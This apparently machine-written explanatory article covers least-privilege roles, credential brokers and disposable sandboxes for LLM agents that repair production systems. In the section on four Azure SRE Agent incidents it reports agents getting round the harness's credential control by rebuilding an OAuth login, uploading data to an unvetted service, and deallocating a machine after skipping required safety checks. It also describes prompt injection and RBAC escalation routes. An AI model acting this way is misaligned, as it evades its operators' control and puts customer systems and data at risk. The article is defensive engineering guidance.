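# Least-privilege credentials and sandboxed execution for LLM agents that diagnose and repair production systems

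## What an operations agent is and what it is allowed to do

An operations agent is a program built around a large language model (LLM) that investigates failures in running software systems and, in some deployments, repairs them. It does work that on-call engineers otherwise do by hand, such as finding the failing part of a system, reading its logs, querying databases, running small scripts and comparing the findings with recent changes. Most of these systems are in production, meaning that they serve real users. A wrong command can stop a shop from taking orders, and the access that helps an agent find a fault can also expose customer records. Companies that deploy such agents therefore give them narrow permissions, run their code in isolated environments and keep passwords out of their reach.

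### From a request to a tool call

A language model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns some of that text into actions, and the two together make up an LLM agent. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, define agentic computing by the repetition involved: a model works for a human user by calling tools in a loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the loop of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

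1. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes.
2. The model processes the prompt and returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command to run.
3. If the model has returned a tool call, the harness executes it and appends the output to the prompt.
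4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a message for the user instead of a tool call.

One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before that message arrives. The output of every call stays in the prompt alongside the instructions, unless the harness shortens the conversation to save space.

Since the harness executes the calls, it can also limit them. Codex adds a message to the prompt that describes which folders the model's commands may write to, whether they have network access, and when to ask the user for permission. That message only informs the model. The limits are enforced by a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a command can reach. Bolin points out that the sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. External tools, which Codex reaches through a common interface called the Model Context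 Protocol, have to enforce their own limits. An operations agent may well use such tools to reach its logs and databases, and a strict sandbox around the shell would not restrict them.

### Authentication and authorization

When the harness calls a server, the request usually carries a credential (a token, key or password) that proves the caller's identity. Authentication checks that identity, and authorization determines whether the caller may perform the requested action. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, warn against confusing the two, because an agent can hold a valid token and still lack its user's authority for a particular action.

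Their review also separates four parties to a tool call: the actor that chooses the action, the user who asked for the task, the runtime that holds the credential, and the service that receives the request. For an operations agent, these might be the model, an engineer, the harness and a database. The database checks only the credential, so if the credential belongs to an account named ops-agent, the database applies that account's permissions regardless of which engineer typed the question or what text led the model to the query.

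### The Kubernetes pieces

Kubernetes is an open-source system for running applications across many machines, and its access rules are a useful example of these checks. The applications run in containers. A container holds a program and the software it depends on, and starts from a stored template called an image. A cluster is a set of machines that run containers, plus a control plane that manages them. Kubernetes starts and stops containers in units called pods. A pod is a group of one or more containers that share storage and a network address.

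Kubernetes' *Pods* describes pods as "relatively ephemeral, disposable entities". Engineers rarely create them individually. They write a deployment, an object that describes an application and the pods it should have, and Kubernetes creates those pods. If an engineer edits the deployment to name a newer image, Kubernetes starts new pods from the edited description and removes the old ones. A rollback repeats this process with the earlier description.

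Containers on one machine normally share its kernel, the core of the operating system, which every program must go through to open a file or use the network. Kubernetes' *Glossary* explains in its entry on Docker that this lets containers run independently within a single Linux system without the overhead of starting and maintaining virtual machines. The separation between two containers therefore depends on the kernel they share.

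A namespace is a named division of a cluster, such as one for each team. A service account is an identity for a program rather than a person, and it belongs to a namespace. According to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, Kubernetes by default puts a short-lived token for a pod's service account inside the pod, and the program there attaches the token to its requests. Model-written code running in the same pod can normally read the token too.

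Requests go to the API server, the front end of the control plane. The Kubernetes documentation on API access gives the order of the checks:

- **Authentication.** The API server rejects a request that it cannot authenticate with the status code 401.
- **Authorization.** It rejects a request that no policy allows with the code 403.
- **Admission control.** Further modules can inspect the contents of a proposed change and reject or alter it. They do not act on requests that merely read.

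For a read, authorization is the last of the three checks. Kubernetes' *Authorization* gives the short list of facts this check uses, including the user, the user's groups, the action, and the object's kind, name and namespace. The list does not include the purpose of the request.

Most clusters express their policies through role-based access control (RBAC). A role lists permissions, and a role binding grants the role to users, groups or service accounts, either within one namespace or across the whole cluster. Access starts from nothing, and each role adds to it. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* states that there are no deny rules, so to narrow an agent's access an operator has to remove its broad role rather than add a stricter one.

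Each permission pairs a kind of object with one or more verbs. The verbs for reading are `get` (fetch one object), `list` (fetch many) and `watch` (receive updates as objects change). The verbs for making changes include `create`, `update`, `patch` (alter part of an object) and `delete`. The `list` verb returns the full contents of every object, so an account that can `list` Secrets, the objects in which Kubernetes stores passwords and tokens, can read those passwords and tokens.

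### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The principle behind narrow roles is least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed in 1975 among eight design principles for protection mechanisms. It says that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued for it mainly because a program with few privileges can do little damage when it goes wrong by accident. In addition, if somebody misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine. This reasoning applies both to an agent that misreads a log and to one that an attacker has misled.

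They also recommended denying access by default, as Kubernetes does. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to cause a refusal that someone soon complains about, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets people in and may go unnoticed.

An agent's job is hard to define in advance. A phone app's developer knows its purpose and can declare its permissions beforehand, but an agent takes its task from a plain-language instruction, and the next instruction may require different permissions. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting service, and then summarise the same issue. The comment requires write access to one text box, while the summary requires no write access. Diagnosis adds another difficulty, since at the start of an incident nobody knows which log or table will show the cause.

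Even a program with narrow permissions can use them on behalf of the wrong person. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells the nearly true story of a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write files in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

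In Hardy's analysis, the compiler failed because it ran with authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's permissions, and could not state which one it was using for a given file, although no single line of its code was wrong. He proposed combining a file's name and the right to use it in one token, called a capability, which the user would hand over with the request. An operations agent with one powerful service account and many users is in the same position as the compiler, because an engineer with no right to read the orders table can ask the agent to read it.

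### Prompt injection and three kinds of harm

A misleading request to an agent need not come from a user. In prompt injection, an agent mistakes text in the data it reads for instructions. For example, a customer might type a sentence into an address field telling any automated assistant to fetch the payment keys. If the application logs the field, the sentence enters the agent's prompt when the agent reads the log. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content causes the agent to misuse the authority of the person it works for.

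It is difficult to filter out all text that could misdirect an agent, because agents have to take some direction from what they read. Tool documentation, for example, is meant to change an agent's behaviour. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish a useful adjustment from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, but current agents lack good ways to establish the origin. They also think that training the model to refuse is not enough, because an attacker can exploit the 1% of cases missed by a check that refuses correctly 99% of the time. They therefore argue for placing firm limits outside the model, and the same argument applies to honest errors.

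Those limits have three kinds of harm to prevent:

- **Unwanted changes.** The agent deletes data, restarts a healthy service or deploys the wrong version. Stopping a service counts here as well, although Saltzer and Schroeder put denial of use in a category of its own.
- **Disclosure of data.** The agent passes customer records, passwords or internal details to someone with no right to them, whether in its answer to a user or in a request to an outside address.
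- **Replacing or evading the controls.** The agent widens its own permissions, switches to a stronger identity, or alters the settings that restrict it.

A list of permissions may not make it obvious that an agent can change the controls that limit it. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that to learn whether a user can open a file, one must also ask whether the user can change the rule about who may open it, and then who may change that rule. In Kubernetes, an account that can create pods in a namespace can create one that runs under a different service account there, and so act with that account's permissions, or one that mounts the namespace's Secrets. A role that includes `create` on pods may therefore grant far more access than it appears to. A related attack on the coding agent Amp led to arbitrary command execution. Christodorescu and colleagues, who classify 11 real attacks, class this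 one as a failure to protect the trusted part of the system from tampering.

### An example: the checkout failure

In this invented example, an online shop runs its checkout service as a deployment in a Kubernetes cluster. A team deploys a new image, and a few minutes later payments begin to fail. The on-call engineer asks an operations agent to find the cause and restore the service.

The agent lists the checkout pods and the recent events, which are short records of what has happened to objects in the cluster, and finds that the new pods keep restarting. Their logs show timeouts on connections to the orders database. The full log file is too large for a prompt, so the model writes a script that counts errors by minute and by image version, and the harness runs it. Nearly all the errors come from the new version. A query on the orders database shows several hundred orders stuck halfway through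 payment. The agent then opens a session inside one of the running containers to inspect the live process and finds that the process never releases its database connections. It rolls the deployment back to the previous image.

| Step | Permission or resource needed | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List pods and events | `list` on pods and events | Reading |
| 2. Read the pods' logs | `get` on `pods/log` | Reading |
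| 3. Run a script over the log file | Somewhere to execute code | Running code |
| 4. Query the orders database | A database login with read rights | Reading |
| 5. Inspect a live process | `create` on `pods/exec` | Running code |
| 6. Roll back the deployment | `patch` or `update` on deployments | Changing |

Only steps 1, 2, 5 and 6 go through the Kubernetes API, so even a well-written Kubernetes role cannot limit what the script does or which tables the database login can open. Step 5 is hard to classify because it is meant only to inspect a process, but opening a session inside a container requires a verb that permits changes. An author on the Kubernetes blog warned in March 2026 that RBAC cannot restrict which commands run in such a session. The permission that lets the agent inspect the process therefore also lets it kill the process, if the container's own settings allow that.

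Engineers have developed five main designs for limiting an agent in a case like this. A read-only agent diagnoses the problem and leaves the rollback to a person. A disposable sandbox runs the log script in an environment created for this task and deleted afterwards. A credential broker keeps the database password outside the sandbox and adds it to approved requests as they leave. Task-scoped permissions give the agent access only to the checkout service, and only during the incident. A write gateway accepts a request for the rollback, checks it against a list of permitted changes and makes the change itself.

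## The case for read-only agents: diagnosis by the agent, changes by people

A read-only agent has permission to inspect a system but not to change it. In the checkout example, it would list the pods, read the logs, query the orders database and report that the failures began with the new image. The on-call engineer would then roll back the image.

Supporters of this design point to how engineers spend their time during an incident. *HolmesGPT agentic troubleshooting built for the cloud native era* (2026), a post from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, argues that finding where to begin is often harder than the fix. The engineer may barely know the service, its original owners may have changed teams, and the evidence is spread across several tools. The post presents this as common experience and gives no figures for how engineers' time divides between diagnosis and repair. HolmesGPT,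 the open-source agent it describes, decides which data to fetch, runs the queries and suggests a fix.

The second argument is safety. A June 2026 walkthrough on the CNCF blog builds an agent whose Kubernetes account can use only the verbs `get` and `list`. The API server refuses every other request, whatever text the model produces. The agent is therefore "allowed to be wrong because being wrong has no consequences", and its builders can try new prompts and models with little risk. The walkthrough recommends starting every agent this way and adding verbs one at a time, each with its own rule and review.

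"No consequences" is too strong, because the model can suggest commands for a person to run, and an engineer who trusts a wrong diagnosis may roll back a healthy service. Tyk, which sells API management software, raises a separate objection in a reply titled *Read-only agents are still a data leak*. The walkthrough is also an easy case because the model has no tools to misuse. The surrounding program fetches the pods, the last 10 events and the last 20 log lines before it calls the model. The read-only restriction matters more in an agent like HolmesGPT, where the model chooses the next query.

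Frey's rule in *VibeOps* is "Read-Only, No Secrets". Frey worries that a model will invent a command that prints database passwords into a chat history, or start changing the cluster and make the incident worse. Google applies the read-only limit to one system, AI Alert, and uses a different system to make changes. In *AI in SRE* (site reliability engineering, Google's term for running production systems), Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe how AI Alert intercepts an alert before it reaches a person. In about two minutes it queries monitoring data, logs, recent changes and dependency graphs, then attaches its findings to the alert with links to the evidence.

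### Where the limit can sit

An instruction in the prompt not to change anything doesn't prevent the agent from making changes. To enforce the limit, an operator can restrict the agent's tools, filter its commands, narrow its credential, or set up separate read-only access to each database.

The harness can leave every tool that makes changes off the list it offers the model. If the model asks for a tool that is not on the list, the harness has nothing to run. This protection fails if any remaining tool accepts arbitrary shell commands or database queries. HolmesGPT lets operators write narrower tools. In one example, the operator fixes the command as `kubectl get pod` (`kubectl` is the Kubernetes command-line client), and the model supplies only the pod's name and namespace. The harness still has to check those two values, because a "name" that contains a semicolon could start a second command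 if it reached a shell.

Tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol can also label a tool as read-only, using the `readOnlyHint` field, but the label does not restrict what the tool can do. The specification's November 2025 revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), requires clients to treat such labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server (a newer revision was released on 28 July 2026). A March 2026 post, Model Context Protocol (2026), warns that a server can label a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway. It recommends network controls or sandboxing to anyone who needs a guarantee. A false label may be worse than none, because a client may skip its usual request for confirmation when a tool is labelled read-only. The same post reports that about 17% of users turn on GitHub's read-only mode, so an optional restriction may not protect most users.

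If the agent has a general shell, the harness can compare each command with a list of permitted ones. This check runs outside the model, so it will stop a plain `kubectl delete`. However, it checks the text of a command, not its effect. The file-search program `find` can delete the files it finds, and a script saved in an earlier step can pass if the filter checks only its file name. A filter catches many mistakes, but it is a weak defence against an injected instruction written to get past it.

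The Kubernetes API server checks the permissions of the agent's account on every request, whether it comes from `kubectl`, a script or a mislabelled tool. This makes the credential the strongest of the limits on Kubernetes, but it covers only requests made with that credential. If an engineer's personal login is on the same machine, or an external tool server uses a more powerful token of its own, the agent may still be able to make changes through those.

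The orders database needs its own login, with permission only to read tables. In PostgreSQL, making a login's transactions read-only by default is weaker protection, because the client can turn that default off for its own session. Even with read-only table permissions, a query can change data by calling a stored function that writes and runs with its owner's rights, so the administrator has to check which functions the login may execute.

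A read replica is a second copy of the database that continuously copies changes from the main one. PostgreSQL rejects writes to the replica from every login, and a slow diagnostic query on it takes no processing power from the main server. The replica may lag by some seconds, which matters if the agent is counting orders that are currently stuck.

### A read-only role for the checkout service

The role below covers steps 1 and 2 of the example and also lets the agent see what the last deployment changed. It resembles the sample on-call role in the March 2026 Kubernetes blog post but omits the permissions for opening sessions inside containers.

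```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  name: checkout-investigator
  namespace: checkout
rules:
  - apiGroups: [""]
    resources: ["pods", "events"]
    verbs: ["get", "list", "watch"]
  - apiGroups: [""]
    resources: ["pods/log"]
    verbs: ["get"]
  - apiGroups: ["apps"]
    resources: ["deployments", "replicasets"]
    verbs: ["get", "list", "watch"]
```

A role binding in the same namespace then grants this role to the agent's service account, `ops-agent`.

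- **`apiVersion`, `kind` and `name`.** These lines tell Kubernetes that the object is an RBAC role and give it a name for the binding to refer to.
- **`namespace: checkout`.** The permissions apply only in this namespace, so the agent cannot read another team's logs. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* recommends this scope wherever possible. It has a cost, since the machines of a cluster belong to no namespace and a role like this cannot grant access to them. If the pods are failing because a machine has run out of disk space, the agent sees only the effects on the pods.
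- **`apiGroups`.** Kubernetes divides its API into groups. The empty string means the core group, which contains pods and events, and `apps` contains deployments.
- **`pods/log`.** Kubernetes treats a pod's logs as a separate resource, so permission to read pods does not include them.
- **`deployments` and `replicasets`.** A ReplicaSet is the object through which a deployment manages one version of its pods. Kubernetes keeps some of the old ones, so the agent can compare the new image with the previous one.
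- **No Secrets.** The role does not mention Secrets, so the agent cannot read them. Kubernetes leaves them out of its built-in `view` role too, because a Secret can hold a service account's credentials and anyone who reads it can act as that account. Permission to read Secrets can therefore turn into permission to make changes.
- **No wildcards.** An asterisk under `resources` would include every kind of object in the group, even kinds that someone adds to the cluster next year.

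Because RBAC permissions only add up, a narrow role doesn't limit an account that also holds a broader one. Robusta, the company behind HolmesGPT, also makes the runner, a program that can fix some problems automatically. Its installation package has two similar-looking settings for the runner's role. According to Robusta's *Read-Only Service Account*, one replaces the built-in rules and the other adds to them, so only the replacement can make the account read-only. Robusta's *RBAC* describes a related problem with HolmesGPT. An operator can give it narrow bindings in two namespaces, but it can still read everything until the operator deletes the cluster-wide binding created during installation, and the next upgrade restores that binding. A newer setting avoids the problem by confining HolmesGPT to the namespace where it is installed.

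Testing the account as well as reading the role is therefore worthwhile. The command `kubectl auth can-i` checks with the API server whether an account may perform an action. Robusta's suggested checks should return yes for listing pods, and no for deleting pods, patching deployments and creating `pods/exec`. However, if an operator specifies a namespace when checking access to machines, the command may return yes even though a real request would fail.

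An agent with a narrow role also needs to know what it may read. When the API server refuses a request, the error identifies what was refused but doesn't list what the account may read. Robusta warns that without this information, HolmesGPT may keep retrying cluster-wide queries or mistake the refusals for a cluster fault. Robusta's solution is to list the permitted namespaces in the prompt. A prompt is enough here because the API server enforces the limit either way, and the instruction only prevents wasted calls.

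### Command execution inside a pod

The role leaves out `pods/exec`, the permission required for step 5. RBAC can limit that permission to named pods but not to particular commands, so an agent that has it can do anything the container's user can, which may include reading the application's passwords and deleting its files.

Until recently, operators could also grant the permission by accident. A session inside a container needs a two-way connection, which Kubernetes can open with the WebSocket protocol. Every WebSocket connection begins with an HTTP GET request, and Kubernetes matched that request to the verb `get`, which is normally used for reading. The security engineer raesene (2024) tested this in *When Is Read Only Not Read Only*, using a role that had only the verbs `get`, `list` and `watch` but included `pods/exec` among its resources. With Kubernetes 1.29, `kubectl exec` failed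 because the user lacked the `create` verb. With 1.31, in which `kubectl` had switched to WebSocket, the same user got a shell. Special tools could already get a shell this way on older versions.

Wildcards made the mistake easier to make. Red Hat's *RBAC rule "get \*" or "get pods/exec" allows exec into Pods* reports the same result for a role that allowed reading everything on OpenShift 4.11, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes. An operator could have written that role believing it was read-only.

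Kubernetes has since closed this route. *KEP-4006*, the proposal for moving these connections to WebSocket, adds a check for `create`. Kubernetes' *Feature Gates* lists the check as on by default from version 1.35, though an operator can switch it off. Sysdig, a security company, advised operators to review their roles before upgrading to that version. On an older cluster, a test of the agent's account should check for `get` on `pods/exec` as well as `create`.

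A similar gap remains in the kubelet, the program that starts containers and reports on them on each machine in a cluster. Monitoring tools have often had `get` permission on the `nodes/proxy` resource so that they can read the kubelet's measurements. Kubernetes (2026) reports that researchers used this permission alone to run commands in any pod on the machines they could reach. The good-practice guide adds that access through `nodes/proxy` bypasses audit logging and admission control. Version 1.36 makes narrower permissions such as `nodes/metrics` and `nodes/stats` permanent, but it still accepts `nodes/proxy`. An operator who wants an agent to read machine-level measurements should grant the narrower permissions and remove `nodes/proxy`.

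In the checkout example, an agent without `pods/exec` would lose little. The logs and the database pointed to the new version, which is enough for an engineer to decide on a rollback, and the session inside the container only explained why that version was failing. Other faults don't show up in the logs, and for those a person would have to open the session. Alternatively, an access broker could open it on the agent's behalf and check each command against an approved list. The March post on the Kubernetes blog recommends this for human engineers. The broker is another command filter, but it runs where the model cannot alter it.

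### Cloud roles that read settings and roles that read data

Outside Kubernetes, "read-only" can describe roles that grant very different access. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* lists the roles that its operations agent always receives. Azure's Reader role lets the agent view resources and their properties, such as a database's size, region and settings. Log Analytics Reader and Monitoring Reader let it query logs and read metrics.

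The difference matters because logs may contain anything an application wrote to them, including customers' names and addresses. A role that reads only settings exposes much less, but it would not have been enough to diagnose the checkout incident, where the evidence was in the logs and the orders table. As a compromise, an operator can grant access to settings on every resource but limit access to data, for example by assigning Reader everywhere and Log Analytics Reader only on the logs of the service under investigation.

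A permission level described as read-only can also include write permissions. Microsoft offers Reader and Privileged levels for its agent and describes Reader as suitable for read-only diagnostics. But both levels include a role called Monitoring Contributor, which lets the agent acknowledge and close alerts and change monitoring settings across the whole subscription (the billing and management unit that contains a customer's resources). Microsoft includes this role so that the agent can handle alerts from start to finish. An agent at the Reader level cannot restart a service, but it could close an alert that an engineer needed to see.

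### A second identity for repairs

In the strictest version of the design, an engineer makes the changes by hand. A common alternative gives the agent one identity for investigation and a second for repairs, which it can use only when someone grants permission. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe similar rules at Google, where an agent's identity must be distinct from any person's and receives access only on demand.

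For the checkout service, the sequence could run as follows:

1. The agent investigates as `ops-agent`, with the role above, and proposes a rollback.
2. An engineer reads the evidence and approves the proposal.
3. An access service issues a credential for a second account, `checkout-repairer`, that expires after 30 minutes.
4. The agent or the engineer uses it to roll back the deployment.
5. The credential expires, and the agent is left with its read-only account.

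The repair role needs only one rule, `get` and `patch` on deployments, and RBAC's `resourceNames` field can limit it to the deployment called `checkout`. But an account that can patch a deployment can replace its image with any other and, like an account that can create pods, can reach the namespace's Secrets and other service accounts. RBAC cannot limit a patch to particular fields, although admission control can. This broad access is the best reason to keep the permission away from an agent that spends most of its time reading logs, some of which contain text written by outsiders. Separating the roles also makes the audit log easier to follow, because every change appears under an account that exists only for repairs.

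Microsoft's Reader level is a working version of this design. When a user asks the agent to restart a service, the agent checks whether its own identity has the necessary role. If not, it asks an administrator to delegate authority by letting it use the administrator's credentials for that operation, and afterwards it returns to its own identity. Ordinary users cannot give this permission.

An earlier description by Microsoft shows the alternative, in which the agent has one identity that can do everything. In its example, a junior engineer asks why an application has lost its connections, and the agent finds a faulty setting. The engineer's role does not allow approving a fix, so the agent sends its plan to an administrator and makes the change after approval, using write permissions it had from the start. Azure would have accepted the change without approval, because only the agent's own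 software checks for it. A bug in that software can therefore lead to an unapproved change in production, whereas with two identities the server would refuse the change.

### How much help without the power to act

Google has published two figures on how much AI helps when people still make the changes. Both use mean time to mitigate, the average time to stop an incident from harming users. Mitigation may come well before anyone repairs the underlying fault.

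The smaller figure is more informative because it comes from an A/B test. Google's Incident Hypothesis tool gives the on-call engineer one likely cause and suggests how to check it, drawing on monitoring data, logs, playbooks and similar past incidents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that mean time to mitigate was 10% lower for incidents handled with the tool than for those handled without it. This comparison helps separate the tool's effect from other causes, such as a quieter month, but the paper gives neither the number of incidents nor a margin of error. Engineers in the comparison group may also have seen AI Alert's findings, which the hypothesis builds on. If so, 10% would understate the total benefit of machine investigation.

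The other figure is a reduction of about 44%, from dashboards that assemble the evidence for each incident and run more than a hundred automatic checks written by Google's product teams. It applies only to "supported incidents", and the paper does not describe the baseline. Teams may well have written checks for the failures they understood best, which would be easier to speed up. The dashboards also let engineers launch fixes from a playbook, so some of the saving could come from acting faster rather than diagnosing faster.

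If investigation takes up most of an incident, a 10% gain from giving the engineer a likely cause looks modest. The engineer still has to check the suggestion, decide what to do and carry it out, and would soon have found the cause of an easy incident anyway. Neither comparison included an agent that made the repair itself, so the figures don't measure how much time Google would lose by keeping its agents read-only. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect the loss to grow. They argue that if AI tools quadruple the amount of code engineers ship, assistance alone will not keep operating costs steady, and some agents will have to act.

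## The case for disposable sandboxes: running diagnostic scripts in isolation

Even with a read-only credential, the script that counts errors in the checkout example can do anything its machine permits, such as reading other files, filling the disk or contacting the internet. A disposable sandbox contains the script, a copy of the data and little else, and the harness destroys it once the script ends.

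Mehta and Agarwal (2026), two engineers on Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, argue for isolation in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, drawing on a year of running the agent in production. They assume that an agent will eventually do whatever its environment permits, whether a poisoned log line misleads it or it goes wrong on its own. They still use narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and human approval, but they call restriction only half of the answer, because a person who has to approve every step is still operating the system by hand. Under the principle "The environment is the policy", they prefer to let the agent act freely inside an isolated environment and to enforce the limits at its boundary, where the agent cannot reach them.

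### Four incidents on Azure SRE Agent

Their argument rests on four incidents, none of which involved an attacker.

While the team was testing a feature for proposing code changes on GitHub, the agent's short-lived token expired. The agent read its own source code, which was on the same machine, and rebuilt a login procedure called the OAuth device-code flow, in which a program displays a short code and a person enters it on a website to grant access. It prompted a researcher to complete the login, then saved the new access token to disk along with a refresh token, which lets its holder obtain further access tokens. The harness was supposed to control what authority the agent received, but the agent bypassed that control, even though a person had to complete the login.

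An alert contained a screenshot, and the agent had no tool for viewing images, so it found a free online service that extracts text from pictures and uploaded the screenshot there. This was a test image, but with a real alert, the same reasonable-looking steps could have put customer data on the server of a company that nobody had vetted.

During an investigation, an agent found a credential that a customer had left in a code repository. It quoted the credential in its findings and saved it to the memory it keeps between sessions, with a reminder never to use it. The credential was now stored in two more places, and nobody replacing it would think to check either.

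An agent had instructions to deallocate virtual machines (stop them and release their hardware) after five safety checks. The logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent recalled an earlier case that it judged similar, in which deallocation had been safe, and deallocated the machine without finishing the checks.

Mehta and Agarwal chose these incidents themselves and do not say how many runs the agent made, so the incidents show what can go wrong but not how often. A sandbox would prevent only some of them. Cutting off the network would have stopped the image upload, and keeping the harness elsewhere would have kept its source code away from the agent. But the agent got the customer's secret through a permitted read, and a sandbox would have returned it to the model with the rest of the output. Microsoft is piloting a filter that removes secrets from tool output before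 the model receives it. The agent was also authorized to deallocate the virtual machine, so preventing that would require judging the risk of each action, which is a separate design problem.

### Moving the harness out

The first design of Azure SRE Agent put the harness, the code the model wrote, the tools and the credentials on one machine. Mehta and Agarwal trace this layout to coding assistants, which run on a developer's computer while the developer watches. With the same layout, any script an unattended agent writes can use the machine's network, files and identity.

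Adding checks to the harness would not have fixed this. A harness can include a hook, a small program that inspects each command before it runs, but generated code on the same machine can edit, stop or bypass the hook.

The team therefore kept the harness, which checks policy and handles credentials, in a trusted environment. Each agent runs its generated code and tools in a separate microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. When the model writes a script, the harness sends it to the microVM through a narrow interface and receives the output the same way. Inside the microVM, the agent can install packages, start processes and inspect any file. Outgoing traffic is blocked unless a rule enforced outside the microVM permits it.

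METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a similar division in Hawk, its system for running evaluations. A trusted runner makes all the calls to the model, and the sandbox where the agent executes commands has no key for the model's service and no outgoing network access by default. Hawk also rejects any user configuration that sets such a key.

Moving the source code away would not be enough to prevent another GitHub incident, because the device-code flow is a public standard that a model may be able to reproduce from its training. Limits on outgoing traffic and the way an isolated script authenticates matter more, and the authentication needs its own design. Microsoft also had to close a gap after the move, because the agent could still perform an action blocked in one tool by using another execution route that bypassed the hooks.

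### The life of a sandbox

For the checkout incident, the harness could run the log script as follows:

1. **Create.** The harness requests a new pod in a namespace reserved for scripts. The model supplies only the text of the script, and the harness takes everything else from a fixed template. Since permission to create pods opens up a namespace's Secrets and service accounts, the reserved namespace should contain neither, apart from the powerless default account that Kubernetes creates in every namespace.
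2. **Load.** The harness fetches the logs with its read-only credential and puts a copy on a storage volume. The script never contacts the log service. The harness can also remove fields that the script does not need, such as customers' addresses.
3. **Run.** The script reads the copy and prints its counts.
4. **Return.** The harness collects the printed text, cuts it to a maximum length and adds it to the prompt.
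5. **Destroy.** The harness deletes the pod, the script and the copied logs.

Some systems carry out the last step, disposal, only in part. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that starts a pod when a user sends the agent a message and stops it after five idle minutes. The platform keeps the storage volume and attaches it to the next pod for that conversation. This lets an agent resume a long task, but a harmful file that one script leaves behind will still be there when the next one runs. A script that counts errors doesn't need a saved volume, because only its output is worth keeping.

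### A job specification, setting by setting

A Job is the Kubernetes object for a task that runs once and ends. The first object below runs the script, and the second blocks the pod's network traffic.

```yaml
apiVersion: batch/v1
kind: Job
metadata:
  name: count-checkout-errors
  namespace: agent-scripts
spec:
  backoffLimit: 0
  activeDeadlineSeconds: 120
  ttlSecondsAfterFinished: 300
  template:
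    spec:
      restartPolicy: Never
      automountServiceAccountToken: false
      securityContext:
        runAsNonRoot: true
        runAsUser: 10001
        seccompProfile:
          type: RuntimeDefault
      containers:
      - name: script
        image: python:3.12-slim
        command: ["python3", "/script/count.py"]
        securityContext:
          readOnlyRootFilesystem: true
          allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
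          capabilities:
            drop: ["ALL"]
        resources:
          limits:
            cpu: "1"
            memory: 512Mi
        volumeMounts:
        - {name: script, mountPath: /script, readOnly: true}
        - {name: logs, mountPath: /logs, readOnly: true}
        - {name: scratch, mountPath: /tmp}
      volumes:
      - name: script
        configMap: {name: count-checkout-errors}
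      - name: logs
        persistentVolumeClaim: {claimName: checkout-logs-copy, readOnly: true}
      - name: scratch
        emptyDir: {sizeLimit: 256Mi}
---
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: block-all-traffic
  namespace: agent-scripts
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: ["Ingress", "Egress"]
```

The settings under `spec` control how long the Job lasts:

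- `backoffLimit: 0` turns off retries. The Kubernetes documentation on Jobs gives the default as six, with a growing delay between attempts, and running a faulty script seven times wastes minutes of an incident. `restartPolicy: Never` prevents restarts inside the same pod. Kubernetes may still occasionally start a program twice, which does no harm if the script changes nothing outside its sandbox.
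- `activeDeadlineSeconds: 120` ends the Job after two minutes. A pod has a field with the same name, so the level matters. Here it covers the whole Job.
- `ttlSecondsAfterFinished: 300` deletes the Job and its pod five minutes after the end. Without this line, Kubernetes keeps them so that people can read the logs, which means that a Job is not disposable by default. The line does not cover the copied logs or the stored script. The harness has to delete those.

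The next group limits what the script can do on its machine:

- `runAsNonRoot` and `runAsUser` make the script run as an ordinary user. Root inside an ordinary container normally has the same user number as root on the host, so a process that escapes as root can do far more damage.
- `seccompProfile` turns on a system-call filter. A system call is a request from a program to the kernel, for example to open a file. `RuntimeDefault` applies the standard filter of the software that runs the containers, which rejects calls that ordinary programs rarely need. Kubernetes applies no filter by default unless an operator has changed the machine's settings.
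- `capabilities: drop: ["ALL"]` removes the separate powers into which Linux divides root's authority, such as changing the owner of any file. `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false` prevents the script from gaining privileges by starting a more powerful program.
- `readOnlyRootFilesystem: true` prevents changes to the files that came with the image. The script can write only to `/tmp`, up to 256 MiB.
- `resources.limits` holds the script to one processor core and 512 MiB of memory, so that it cannot starve other programs on the machine.

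Two settings isolate the script. `automountServiceAccountToken: false` keeps the service account's token out of the pod, so the script has no credentials for the API server. The NetworkPolicy applies to every pod in the namespace and lists no permitted traffic, so Kubernetes blocks all their traffic.

Because the script's network access is blocked, a separate pod should load the logs, either in a different namespace or under its own NetworkPolicy. Engineers often load data with an init container, which runs before the main container in the same pod. But a NetworkPolicy applies to the whole pod, so letting an init container download the logs would give the script the same network access.

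A network policy can also block less than its name suggests. Kubernetes' *Kata-Isolated Per-Owner Agent Warm Pool on AKS*, a worked example for Microsoft's cloud, warns that a cluster will silently ignore these policies if its network software does not enforce them. The example's policy permits traffic to any destination on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. Red Hat's guide to running the agent OpenClaw includes a similar policy, called "default-deny-egress". Either policy would have let through an upload to a public text-recognition site. An operator should test the block by running a Job that tries to reach an outside address and checking that the connection fails.

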